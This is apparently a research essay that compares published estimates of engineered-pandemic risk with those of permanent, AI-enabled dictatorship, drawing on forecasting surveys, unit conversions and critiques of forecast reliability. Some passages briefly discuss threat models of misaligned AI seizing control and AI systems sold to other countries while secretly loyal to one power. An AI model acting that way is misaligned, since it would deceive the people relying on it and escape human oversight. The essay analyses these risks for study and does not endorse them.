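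The institute has since begun to collect forecasts from AI models as well. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) is a dashboard on which several leading models estimate biological and other catastrophic risks every week, including how the risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected. This could solve the problem of forecasts that are out of date within months. But the models research their answers on the web, where they can find the published human estimates, so agreement between the two would not be independent confirmation. (The announcement, Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), also cites a 0.3% estimate by experts. That one is the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 and has nothing to do with the 0.3% yearly risk of an epidemic.)

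### How developers classify the risk

AI companies test their own models for dangerous biological abilities and decide which safeguards each one needs. In 2025 OpenAI warned that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats, and TIME reported that a new Claude model had triggered additional biological safeguards at Anthropic. A company can reasonably take such precautions while the chance of an attack is still very small, so we can't infer from these classifications whether the yearly risk is 0.3% or 1.5%.

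Righetti tries to connect the two. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, treats about $100 billion of damage as severe harm. He values each life at about $8.75 million, so 12,000 additional deaths come to about $105 billion a year. By that calculation, AI that crossed both of his thresholds would meet OpenAI's standard for severe harm. But the result barely exceeds $100 billion, and his estimate of deaths is uncertain by a factor of more than a hundred.

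Some newer tests measure a model's ability to do research rather than its ability to help novices. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes several that OpenAI published in November. In one, the model predicts which hypotheses an unpublished experiment will support. In another, it invents new methods in computational biology, and in a third, it carries out parts of a simulated laboratory project on harmless organisms. These abilities are closer to Righetti's scenario of AI that makes discoveries, in which the death toll rises more than the number of epidemics. Trials with novices can't measure that danger because they test whether people can learn to do what experts can already do.

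There is also a little new evidence about who might want such help. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed five cases in which people concealed their countries while asking Claude for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins. Asking for such help doesn't show that someone is planning an attack, and Righetti's model requires an estimate of how many such people would go on to release a virus. If these people had used a downloaded model instead, its developer would have had no record of the requests.

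## What happens when the same people are asked about both risks?

In a 2025 survey of 272 AI experts, specialists gave similar chances of a catastrophe within five years from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks (21%) and from AI-driven centralisation of power (18%). But both categories are much broader than the risks in the open-weights debate. Other surveys leave out engineered pandemics or permanent dictatorship, merge them with something else, or ask about something other than probability.

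Comparing estimates from different authors is usually worse than comparing one person's estimates of both risks. Torges (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, gives a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. This is about seven times Ord's 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, but Torges assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers want, while Ord's estimate depends on neither assumption. Torges and Ord may also differ in how readily they give high probabilities in general.

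Asking the same people about both risks removes much of that last problem. Suppose a pessimist gives one risk 10% and another 5%, while an optimist gives them 0.1% and 0.05%. Their estimates differ a hundredfold, but both consider the first risk twice as likely as the second. Someone who compared the pessimist's figure for the first risk with the optimist's figure for the second would conclude that the first was 200 times as likely.

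Asking the same people about both risks works only if they are about equally pessimistic on both subjects, and they may not be. In the 2022 tournament, the biorisk experts' median probability of extinction from engineered pathogens was a hundred times the superforecasters', but for natural pathogens it was less than six times as high. A panel consisting mostly of people who worry about one of the two risks could therefore give a misleading comparison.

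### A survey of 272 AI experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. For each of 24 risks, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, that the risk might cause over the next five years. They did this once assuming that nobody took new measures against AI risks, and again assuming that governments and organisations made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts.

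| | Weapons and cyberattacks | Power centralisation |
|---|---|---|
| Experts who claimed relevant knowledge | 84 | 80 |
| Chance of catastrophe by 2030, no new measures | 21% | 18% |
| Chance of catastrophe by 2030, pragmatic measures | 12% | 11% |
| Share of all experts naming it among their top three concerns | 26.8% | 23.5% |

The probabilities are means. With no new measures, their 95% confidence intervals run from about 15% to 28% for weapons and cyberattacks and from 12% to 25% for power centralisation, so the gap between them is very weak evidence that respondents thought one risk more likely than the other.

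The two probabilities also come from partly different people, because participants rated only the risks they said they knew about. If knowledge of one subject were unrelated to knowledge of the other, only about 25 people would have rated both. Specialists may be unusually worried about their own subject, and how much so may differ between weapons specialists and people who study power. The question about top concerns avoids this problem because every expert could choose from the whole list. Weapons and cyberattacks came first and power centralisation second.

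Neither category isolates the risk at issue in the open-weights debate. The first includes malware, autonomous weapons and nuclear weapons as well as biological ones. The second includes an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, which can happen without anyone seizing power. Saeri and colleagues note that an AI system that helps make a bioweapon could plausibly belong under a third heading, "dangerous capabilities", which received 21.5%.

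The definition of catastrophe is just as broad. More than a million deaths would qualify, but so would $100 billion in damage, which a cyberattack could cause without killing anybody. The scale does distinguish a seizure of power from a permanent one. An authoritarian takeover counts as "severe", one level below catastrophic, while authoritarian lock-in or a global collapse of democracy counts as catastrophic. But participants gave a single probability for all kinds of catastrophe, so there is no way to tell how much of the 18% is for lock-in.

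Saeri and colleagues suspect that lock-in may be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. If they are right, one catastrophe in the table could be a hundred times as severe as another with a similar probability.

The absolute figures also look high. Even with pragmatic measures, the experts gave all 24 risks, including exposure to toxic content, at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their participants were not trained forecasters and may have been more worried than AI experts in general. The similarity of the two figures is more informative than their size, although it could partly reflect a habit of giving most serious-sounding risks a 10–20% chance.

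### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel that makes forecasts about AI in regular surveys, or waves. The panel had 339 experts in November 2025 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). They included highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public also answer the surveys.

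Wave 9 ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and was about major risks. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's published highlights, includes no questions about engineered pandemics or a permanent loss of political freedom. But the same experts did answer one question about mass death and another about democracies becoming authoritarian.

The first asked how likely AI was to cause a global catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity within five years. Experts answered for a world in which AI progress to 2030 is slow, leaving AI a capable assistant to human workers, and for one in which it is rapid, and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute later published the overall medians too:

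| AI progress to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The estimated risk by 2050 or 2100 is five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress, and the estimated risk by 2030 is about twelve times as high. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress would leave governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would kill a tenth of humanity, because some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting first.

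The importance of the rapid scenario depends on how likely it is. In an earlier wave, the average expert expected 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that progress had been rapid. The institute originally described this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, but changed the wording after critics pointed out that it had asked a different question. If we still treat it loosely as a 23% chance, the rapid scenario accounts for about 1.15 of the 2 percentage points of risk by 2050. For anyone who thinks rapid progress is more likely than that, the overall estimate rises from 2% towards 5%.

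None of these figures is an estimate of the chance of an AI-assisted pandemic. They cover other kinds of AI catastrophe, and the question was about catastrophes "directly caused by AI". Forecasters could reasonably disagree about whether that includes a pandemic that a person started with a chatbot's help.

A separate question about catastrophes from any cause clearly includes pandemics. The experts' median was 4.2% by 2050 and 10% by 2100, so their estimates for a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity should generally be lower. The biorisk experts in the 2022 tournament gave a 3% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill that many people by 2100, which is consistent with this.

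The same experts answered both questions, so the institute also divided each expert's probability of an AI catastrophe by that expert's probability of a catastrophe from any cause. The median expert attributed 67% of the total risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and roughly 30% if it is slow. If a future wave asked about both permanent dictatorship and engineered pandemics, the same calculation would show how many experts think each is more likely.

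The institute's political question was how many of the world's ten largest economies would count as authoritarian in 2040 on the Economist Intelligence Unit's index of democracy. China and Russia do now. Without any assumption about AI, the median expert and the median superforecaster both expected the number to stay about the same. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that two of the other eight would become authoritarian, and a 5% chance that the total would reach five or more. Those who expected higher totals thought AI would strengthen surveillance, censorship and repression.

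That 25% is five times the experts' figure for mass death by 2050 in the same scenario, even though it covers ten fewer years. But the political event is far milder than one that kills over 800 million people. It could consist of two countries becoming authoritarian in the 2030s and democratic again in the 2040s, without anyone using AI to seize power. The answers do show that many people who take both possibilities seriously consider large democracies fairly vulnerable if AI advances quickly.

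Wave 9 also included a question about much smaller disasters, in which an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of one by 2050, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or AI-introduced errors in critical infrastructure. They mentioned deliberate use of AI as a weapon less often, so this question too gives little information about pandemics.

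Wave 9 does provide a check on the survey by Saeri and colleagues. Its experts gave at most a one-in-four chance of such an event by 2031 from any AI-related cause. Saeri's specialists gave a 21% chance from weapons and cyberattacks alone, by a slightly earlier date. Their survey used the same financial threshold but a far higher one for deaths. Some of the difference could come from harms to rights and democracy, which Saeri and colleagues counted and the institute did not. Even so, the specialists were probably much more pessimistic than the institute's panel.

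The institute's AIRO dashboard also includes AI models' forecasts on human-caused epidemics and on "AI-enabled human disempowerment", a phrase that could cover rule by AI systems as well as by people with AI. On the question also put to the human panel, the probability of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050, the models' median was 6%, three times the experts' figure, and individual models ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

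### What attendees at a summit wanted

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for people who lead work on existential risk and AI safety, surveyed attendees. Fifty-nine agreed to let the organisers publish their answers. Their median estimate of the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

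This question combines outcomes that a comparison of the two risks needs to separate. Extinction could come from an engineered pandemic or from misaligned AI. Disempowerment could mean an AI takeover, and perhaps also a permanent dictatorship, although at least one human would still hold a lot of power. Respondents also interpreted disempowerment differently, so two people who expected the same future could have given very different answers. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad. Another wouldn't call it disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on the future.

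The organisers also asked where people working on existential risk should direct more or less effort. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more or much more effort on AI-enabled human takeover, such as a permanent authoritarian state. It averaged +0.78 on a scale from −2 to +2, while takeover by misaligned AI averaged −0.14. The written summary gives no score for bioterrorism. One respondent wanted less effort on bioterrorism because they thought national security agencies were likely to deal with it soon. They wanted more effort on authoritarian states because they thought those same agencies were the likely source of that danger.

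As this respondent's reasoning shows, someone may want more effort on takeover because they think too few people are working on it, even if they don't think it is more likely than a pandemic.

One critic argued that the organisers selected attendees partly for their similar views, gave them memos in which prominent people called for more work on AI-enabled takeover, and then presented the survey results as the opinion of the field's leaders. The critic guessed that the invited circle represented about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. The question about effort was also ambiguous, because some attendees might have voted for more of everything while others assumed a fixed budget.

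An organiser accepted that the attendees were a selected group and that some talks and popular memos had emphasised takeover. But the organisers had soon switched to ranking memos by attendees' votes, and memos about the dangers of AI that obeys its controllers were popular. The organiser also thought that many people had probably completed the survey before they read the memos or saw the full agenda, but did not have complete data to confirm this.

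The reply makes it less likely that the memos alone produced the result. It doesn't address how the participants were selected, and the memos may have been popular only because the people invited already agreed with one another. The 43 votes are good evidence of what one influential circle wanted to work on in early 2026, but not of how likely a takeover is.

### Why concern is not probability

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), an older and much larger survey, has a different limitation. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. Among other things, they asked how much concern various scenarios deserved, including authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations and dangerous groups using AI to make tools such as engineered viruses. More than half of the researchers thought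 six of the scenarios, including authoritarian control, deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern.

The same researchers rated both scenarios, but their ratings don't show which one they consider more likely. They rated their concern, which depends on how bad an outcome would be as well as how likely it is, and perhaps on whether anyone can prevent it. A researcher could be extremely concerned about authoritarian control because governments already use AI for surveillance, and also extremely concerned about an engineered virus that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a billion people. The two ratings would be identical despite an enormous difference in probability. The scenario about authoritarian rulers also doesn't require them to stay in power forever, or even to have come to power with AI's help.

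Ratings of importance can also change when the danger has not. For its 2026 *Global Risk Report*, the United Nations surveyed 1,300 people in 155 countries about 28 risks. Concern about AI and other new technologies, including the concentration of power, had risen sharply, while biological risks and new pandemics had fallen more in perceived importance than any other risk. The report links the fall to a shift in attention six years after COVID-19. A year earlier, the experts in the 2025 biorisk study had estimated that AI could make a human-caused epidemic up to five times as likely.

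## Can the estimates be put on one scale?

None of these surveys asked the same people specifically about both permanent dictatorship and engineered pandemics, so comparing the two requires using different authors' estimates. The estimates also cover different periods, but these are easy to reconcile. The table below converts the main estimates to a yearly rate and a probability per century, assuming constant yearly risk, and lists them from most to least likely. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, estimated the risk of extinction in three ways, and the table uses the figure they extrapolated from past terrorist attacks and wars.

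| Source | Event | Threshold | Period | Stated | Yearly | Per century |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | AI-enabled coup | United States only | 30 years | 10% | 0.35% | 30% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Human-caused epidemic | Over 100,000 deaths | 2028 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 26% |
| Righetti | Epidemic caused by a lone attacker or very small group | At least 10,000 deaths | One year | 0.15% | 0.15% | 14% |
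| Ord | Engineered pandemic | Existential catastrophe | 100 years | 1 in 30 | 0.034% | 3.3% |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Engineered pandemic | Extinction | 2008–2100 | 2% | 0.022% | 2.2% |
| Williams, biorisk experts | Engineered pathogen | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2022–2100 | 1% | 0.013% | 1.3% |
| Caplan | Totalitarian world government | Lasts 1,000 years or more | 1,000 years | 5% | 0.005% | 0.5% |
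| 80,000 Hours (Clare, revised) | Entrenched totalitarian regime | Lasts indefinitely | About 100 years | 0.3% | 0.003% | 0.3% |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie | Biological terrorism and warfare | Extinction | One year | 0.00019% | 0.00019% | 0.019% |
| Williams, superforecasters | Engineered pathogen | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2022–2100 | 0.01% | 0.00013% | 0.013% |

### Checking the conversions

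Caplan's 5% over ten centuries is 1 − 0.95^(1/10), or 0.51% per century, almost exactly what dividing by ten gives. Davidson's 10% over 30 years is 1 − 0.9^(1/30), or 0.35% a year. Simple multiplication works less well for larger risks. A risk of 0.3% a year implies an average of 0.3 epidemics per century, but the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.997^100, or 26%, because some centuries would have two or more. The 1.5% a year that experts gave if AI matched top virologists is 78% per century, while multiplying by 100 would give 150%.

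Some well-known estimates can't go in the table because they have no time limit. They include the AI Futures Project's 2% to 20% for a company chief becoming dictator and Althaus's "perhaps even more than 1%" for a regime that holds part of the future.

Yearly and per-century figures are easy to confuse, and Aird's database contains an example. Millett and Snyder-Beattie based one of their other estimates on a yearly chance of 0.002% to 0.1% that an accident in American research on dangerous pathogens would cause a global pandemic. They multiplied this by eight to include deliberate misuse and research in other countries, and assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would be an existential catastrophe. The result is 0.0000016% to 0.00008% a year. The database gives the top of the range as 0.008% a year, which is the paper's figure for a century. This error makes the range span a factor of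 5,000 instead of 50, and makes its upper end about a quarter of Ord's estimate instead of about a four-hundredth. Aird also guessed that the estimate might concern natural pandemics, but it does not.

The same database includes an earlier attempt at a common scale. It converts eight estimates of total existential risk to probabilities per century, which have a mean of 18.2% and a median of 17.6%. Although the mean and median are close, the entries range from about 1% to 51%. One is the chance that our present civilisation will not survive the century, another is the chance of extinction within five centuries, and a third is for "global catastrophic risk". The conversion gives the estimates a common period, but they still refer to different events, so it is hard to say what their average measures.

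### The ranking depends on the pair

For the most severe outcomes, either risk can have the higher estimate. Each number below is a dystopia estimate divided by a pandemic estimate, both per century, so a number under 1 means the pandemic is more likely.

| | Ord | Sandberg and Bostrom | Biorisk experts | Millett and Snyder-Beattie | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.4 | 27 | 40 |
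| Clare, revised | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 16 | 24 |

The estimates from Clare and Ord imply that permanent dystopia is about a tenth as likely as a civilisation-ending engineered pandemic, while those from Caplan and from Millett and Snyder-Beattie imply that it is 27 times as likely.

The choice of pandemic estimate matters far more here than the choice of dystopia estimate, because the five pandemic estimates differ by a factor of about 260 and the two dystopia estimates by a factor of less than two. The dystopia estimates are this close only because 80,000 Hours revised its calculation. With Clare's original 0.003%, pandemics would rank above dystopia in all five columns.

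A reader could even get both rankings from Millett and Snyder-Beattie's paper. One of their three estimates is the 2% from the 2008 survey, which is about four times Caplan's figure per century. They call the estimates they based on historical data conservative, because these leave out what they consider the main source of future risk, technology that lets many more people build advanced bioweapons. So the ratio of 27 compares Caplan's overall judgement about dystopia with a pandemic figure that Millett and Snyder-Beattie think omits the main danger.

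Two very different events at the top of the first table have nearly the same annual probability, 0.35% for Davidson's coup and 0.3% for the baseline epidemic. The epidemic could start anywhere but would have to kill about one person in 80,000 to count. The coup would have to happen in the United States, and it might kill nobody but leave over 300 million people under a ruler they couldn't remove.

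Coups also vary a lot in how bad they would be, and Davidson's 10% covers all of them. In The Cognitive Revolution's transcript, he says that rule by ten people would be very bad but still better than rule by one, because ten people have more varied moral views and have to compromise. He also thinks it matters how competent the rulers are and whether they let other ideas flourish.

Using expected deaths instead of probability as the common unit works for epidemics but not for permanent dystopia. Caplan makes a calculation of this kind at Econlib (2008), valuing a life at $10 million and concluding that a one-in-a-million lifetime risk to seven billion people has an expected cost of $70 billion. Totalitarian governments have also killed many people, perhaps over 100 million in the twentieth century according to 80,000 Hours. But a permanent dystopia is an existential catastrophe because the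 survivors and their descendants can never get out, and a count of deaths doesn't measure that.

### From 100,000 deaths to extinction

Comparing the epidemic baseline with Ord's figure requires knowing how often an epidemic that kills 100,000 people would go on to kill a billion, 10,000 times as many, and how often a disaster of that size would end in extinction. The 2008 survey gives a rough answer for most of this range. Its medians imply that about a third of engineered pandemics that killed a million people would kill a billion, and a fifth of those would kill everyone.

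The survey didn't ask about 100,000 deaths. To fill this gap, one can borrow the pattern Millett and Snyder-Beattie used for terrorism, in which an attack with ten times the death toll is about a third as likely (10^−0.5, or 0.32). Then the yearly risk of extinction is

0.3% × 0.32 × 1/3 × 1/5 ≈ 0.006%

or about 0.6% per century. That is a fifth of Ord's estimate and twice Clare's. It implies that about one mass-casualty epidemic in 50 would end in extinction.

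This bridge is weak because other sources give very different ratios. All of these results start from the same 0.3%:

| Assumption | Extinction per century |
|---|---|
| 2008 ratios, but a third of billion-death pandemics end in extinction (2022 biorisk experts) | 1% |
| 2008 ratios for engineered pandemics | 0.6% |
| 2008 ratios, but an eightieth of billion-death pandemics end in extinction (2022 superforecasters) | 0.04% |
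| Terrorism pattern up to five billion deaths, then a one-in-ten chance of extinction | 0.013% |
| 2008 ratios for natural pandemics | 0.008% |
| One in 10,000 (Millett and Snyder-Beattie's assumption for pandemics caused by research) | 0.003% |

The highest result is about 350 times the lowest. Millett and Snyder-Beattie call their one in 10,000 "somewhat arbitrary" and excessively conservative, so the bottom row is probably too low. The row for natural pandemics is harder to dismiss because Parry and colleagues, whose survey also produced a median of 0.3%, counted accidental releases as well as deliberate ones. An outbreak of an unmodified virus that escaped from a laboratory would presumably grow like a natural one, and the survey doesn't show how much of the 0.3% comes from such accidents.

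Another problem with the 2008 ratios is that they describe the biggest engineered pandemic before 2100, which is by definition worse than a typical one. The terrorism pattern is also a doubtful guide to contagious disease, because it comes from attacks with chemical as well as biological weapons. Unlike a virus, a chemical weapon can't replicate, so the attackers' supply limits the harm it can do.

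### From a coup to permanent world control

The missing steps for dystopia run from a coup in the United States to control of the rest of the world, and then to a regime that never ends. If Davidson's 10% and Clare's 0.3% were parts of one calculation, about 3% of coups would go all the way. Two steps at about 18% each would have this effect:

10% × 18% × 18% ≈ 0.3%

This conversion is even weaker than the one for pandemics because it is circular. The 3% is Clare's estimate divided by Davidson's, so multiplying it by Davidson's just gives Clare's again. The 3% also mixes periods, since Clare's estimate covers a century and Davidson's covers 30 years. At a constant yearly risk, Davidson's 10% becomes 30% over a century, and the share of coups that become permanent falls to about 1%. The 3% is right only if nearly all the risk of a coup falls within the 30 years. Davidson does expect the risk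 to pass, but then the 30% per century in the table greatly overstates his estimate.

The ranking depends on what share of AI-enabled coups would lead to a permanent world dictatorship. Suppose the total risk of an AI-enabled coup this century is 10%. The coup route alone would be as likely as Ord's pandemic if one coup in three led to such a dictatorship, and it would match Millett and Snyder-Beattie's figure if about one in 500 did. Someone who thinks the first ruler with superintelligent AI could easily dominate everybody else might accept one in three, while someone who thinks world domination would be extremely hard, as Clare does, could still accept one in 500.

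A conversion based on the 10% estimate leaves out some routes to permanent dictatorship that don't start with an American coup. In one scenario Davidson describes to Docker, the United States stays democratic and isn't far ahead in AI. China develops powerful AI a few years later, and Xi Jinping uses it to secure his rule indefinitely. Davidson calls this a permanent loss for the world, even though it affects only one country. In another scenario, the United States has an enormous lead and takes control of other countries, either by force or by selling them AI systems that are secretly loyal to American interests.

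### Why a constant yearly risk is a poor assumption

The last two columns of the first table treat 2090 as exactly as dangerous as 2028. If the risk changes, the probability over T years is

P = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…(1 − a_T)

where a₁ is the risk in the first year, a₂ the risk in the second, and so on. Very different sequences can give the same total. For illustration, a risk of 2% a year for five years followed by no risk at all comes to 9.6% per century, and a steady 0.1% a year comes to 9.5%. But over the next five years, the first risk is 9.6% and the second only 0.5%. For a technology that may transform the world within a few years, this difference matters more than most of the others in the table.

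Assumptions about timing can change which risk looks larger. Caplan expects it to take many centuries to settle whether permanent dystopia happens. Someone who accepted his 5% estimate but thought AI would settle this by 2100 would put nearly all of the risk in this century, making dystopia more likely than Ord's estimate for an engineered pandemic. The epidemic baseline is even less suited to conversion, because the experts were asked only about 2028 and none of them gave the 26% figure for a century. Millett and Snyder-Beattie write that better vaccines and diagnostics could lower the risk of extinction from disease by many orders of magnitude, while easier ways to build pathogens could raise it.

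People can also agree about the long run but disagree widely about timing. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports on a project from April and May 2023 with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Asked about the next thousand years, the concerned group gave a median of 40% for a set of very bad outcomes from AI, and the sceptics gave 30%. The concerned group put most of its probability before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs much more evenly. The median year in which they expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. Converting the thousand-year estimates to a constant yearly risk hides this difference, because it gives similar figures of 5% and 3.5% per century.

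### What counts as an existential catastrophe

The project's main question was how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe before 2100. After eight weeks of reading and discussion, the concerned group's median was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The Forecasting Research Institute counted only extinction and unrecoverable collapse as existential catastrophes. It defined the collapse as one starting before 2100 in which, for at least a million years, either the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year or the population stays below a million.

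This definition leaves out unrecoverable dystopia. The institute had wanted to stay closer to Ord's definition, but after interviewing experts it couldn't find a satisfactory way to decide whether such a dystopia had happened. Its advisers from the concerned side thought that extinction and collapse would cover enough of what worried them.

A commenter named Ryan objected to the emphasis on extinction, which he thought was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes from AI in general. The institute replied that its definition also covered collapse, and that it had asked about more than 60% of humans dying within five years. The sceptics' median estimate for that was 1% and the concerned group's was 32%, so the two groups disagreed about more than how hard it is to kill everyone.

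Ryan then argued that even with collapse included, the definition captured only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes he expected from AI takeover. He thought AI systems that seized control would probably make the economy grow enormously, and might keep some humans alive out of slight kindness or because killing them served no purpose. Humanity would lose its future without output or population falling below the threshold. He added that totalitarian lock-in probably wouldn't cause such a collapse either.

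The question about 60% of humans dying would also exclude some of these scenarios, because hardly anyone dies in them. The institute told Ryan that details like these would help it write better definitions.

The definition of existential catastrophe matters even more for comparing dystopia with pandemics. Ord's definition includes both a pandemic that killed everyone and a dictator who ruled eight billion people forever with a growing economy. The institute's main question counts the pandemic but not the dictatorship. Someone who accepted Caplan's 5% would therefore still answer that question with a probability close to zero for permanent dictatorship.

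The thousand-year question came closer to including dystopia. Besides extinction and the loss of half the population, it covered a fall in people's average rating of their own lives to below 4 out of 10. A brutal world dictatorship might meet that test, but a comfortable one like the regime in Kastner's scenario would not. A few decades of misery could also count, although they would not be permanent. So although the sceptics' 30% is much higher than 0.12%, it is not an estimate of permanent dystopia.

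Althaus's estimate also raises the question of how to count a regime that controls only part of the future. He says this possibility matters much more to someone who mainly wants to prevent extreme suffering than to someone who mainly wants humanity to achieve a very good future. If a regime tortured people in a tenth of the inhabited universe, the person hoping for a very good future might say that humanity had kept nine-tenths of its potential, while the person trying to prevent suffering might consider the outcome worse than extinction.

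Ryan suggested testing for AI takeover by asking whether the AI systems in control could easily kill or torture humans. The institute thought this was a helpful direction for future surveys. Many dictators can already do that to the people they rule, so a test for human rulers would also have to specify how much of the world they control and for how long.

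## How reliable are the estimates?

Putting the estimates on one scale doesn't make them accurate. Nobody can check a forecast of extinction by 2100 yet. Researchers have checked some easier forecasts by the same people, but the results so far don't indicate who is right about extinction.

### Short-run accuracy

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Their topics included bioweapons, nuclear weapons, green energy and AI. Superforecasters were almost exactly as accurate as experts answering questions in their own field. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was small enough to be due to chance.

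Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat either of the very simple rules of assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. These rules had an advantage, since many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but not enough to beat the trend rule.

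The worst misses were on AI. These are the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
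| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts in the institute's later biorisk survey made a similar mistake when they expected AI to take years longer than it did to match top virologists. But forecasters have also overestimated technology. In 2024, machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million.

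The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' short-run accuracy with their views on long-term risks and found that the correlations were all close to zero. The most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the others. The experts' better results on AI are therefore not good evidence that their higher estimates of extinction risk are more accurate.

Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, had expected an unclear result, and he explains why in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Short-run questions are about narrow indicators, such as the cost of the largest AI training run, while long-run risk depends on how a technology spreads through society over decades and how governments respond. People who disagreed sharply about the risk often gave similar short-run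 forecasts, so the outcomes couldn't show which of them was right. In the institute's later project with people who were worried about AI and people who were sceptical, the two groups' estimates began about 25 percentage points apart. The groups looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might narrow the gap, and they expected the best one to narrow it by about one point.

Forecasts of rare events are even harder to check. Suppose someone gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1% chance, and none of them happens. If the forecasts were right, the chance of this was 0.99^100, or 37%, so the result is little evidence against them. It would take about 300 disasters for the chance to fall below 5%, and nobody has that many unrelated threats to civilisation to forecast. Permanence adds another difficulty, because twenty years of dictatorship are equally consistent with a regime that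 will last forever and one that will last fifty years.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), before the tournament, that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback is slow and good short-term stand-ins for long-term outcomes are hard to find. The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030, but at least one of them won't show which group forecasts pandemics better, because both expected about two international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths by then.

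The institute paid forecasters bonuses for accuracy on short-run questions, but not for the extinction estimates it emphasises. Karger describes a separate experiment in which 1,500 members of the public answered questions that would soon resolve. The 500 who had no reward for accuracy did worse than the 500 who did. Another 500, rewarded for predicting what superforecasters would say, did about as well as those rewarded for accuracy.

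### Percentages and "1 in X"

The institute also asked 912 college graduates about extinction, and got wildly different answers from the same pool of people when it changed the question. At first they gave percentages. In a follow-up survey, they saw ten examples of known probabilities and then filled in the X in "1 in X". The examples included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn's chance of becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The medians were:

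| Event by 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X", after the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

The first median estimate of extinction is 750,000 times the second, so at least one must be wrong by orders of magnitude. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal attributes the drop to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. Anchoring could have distorted both answers, because the examples pull people towards lottery odds and a request for a percentage suggests a number between 1 and 100.

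The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the experiment can't separate their effects. In later work, the institute removed the least likely examples, and several respondents chose the lowest number still on the list. They may have meant "extremely unlikely" without having a particular number in mind.

When Rodriguez and Harris published their interview, the institute hadn't yet tried this on superforecasters or experts. Their estimates would probably shift much less, since superforecasters are used to small probabilities and many of the experts had settled opinions. But even a much smaller, tenfold shift would lower the biorisk experts' estimate for extinction from engineered pathogens from 1% to 0.1%.

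The lower answers aren't necessarily more accurate. During the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies of a bee or wasp sting. She first guessed less than one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she raised her estimate to 1 in 70,000, which is closer to the true answer of about 1 in 50,000. This is only one guess, so it proves little.

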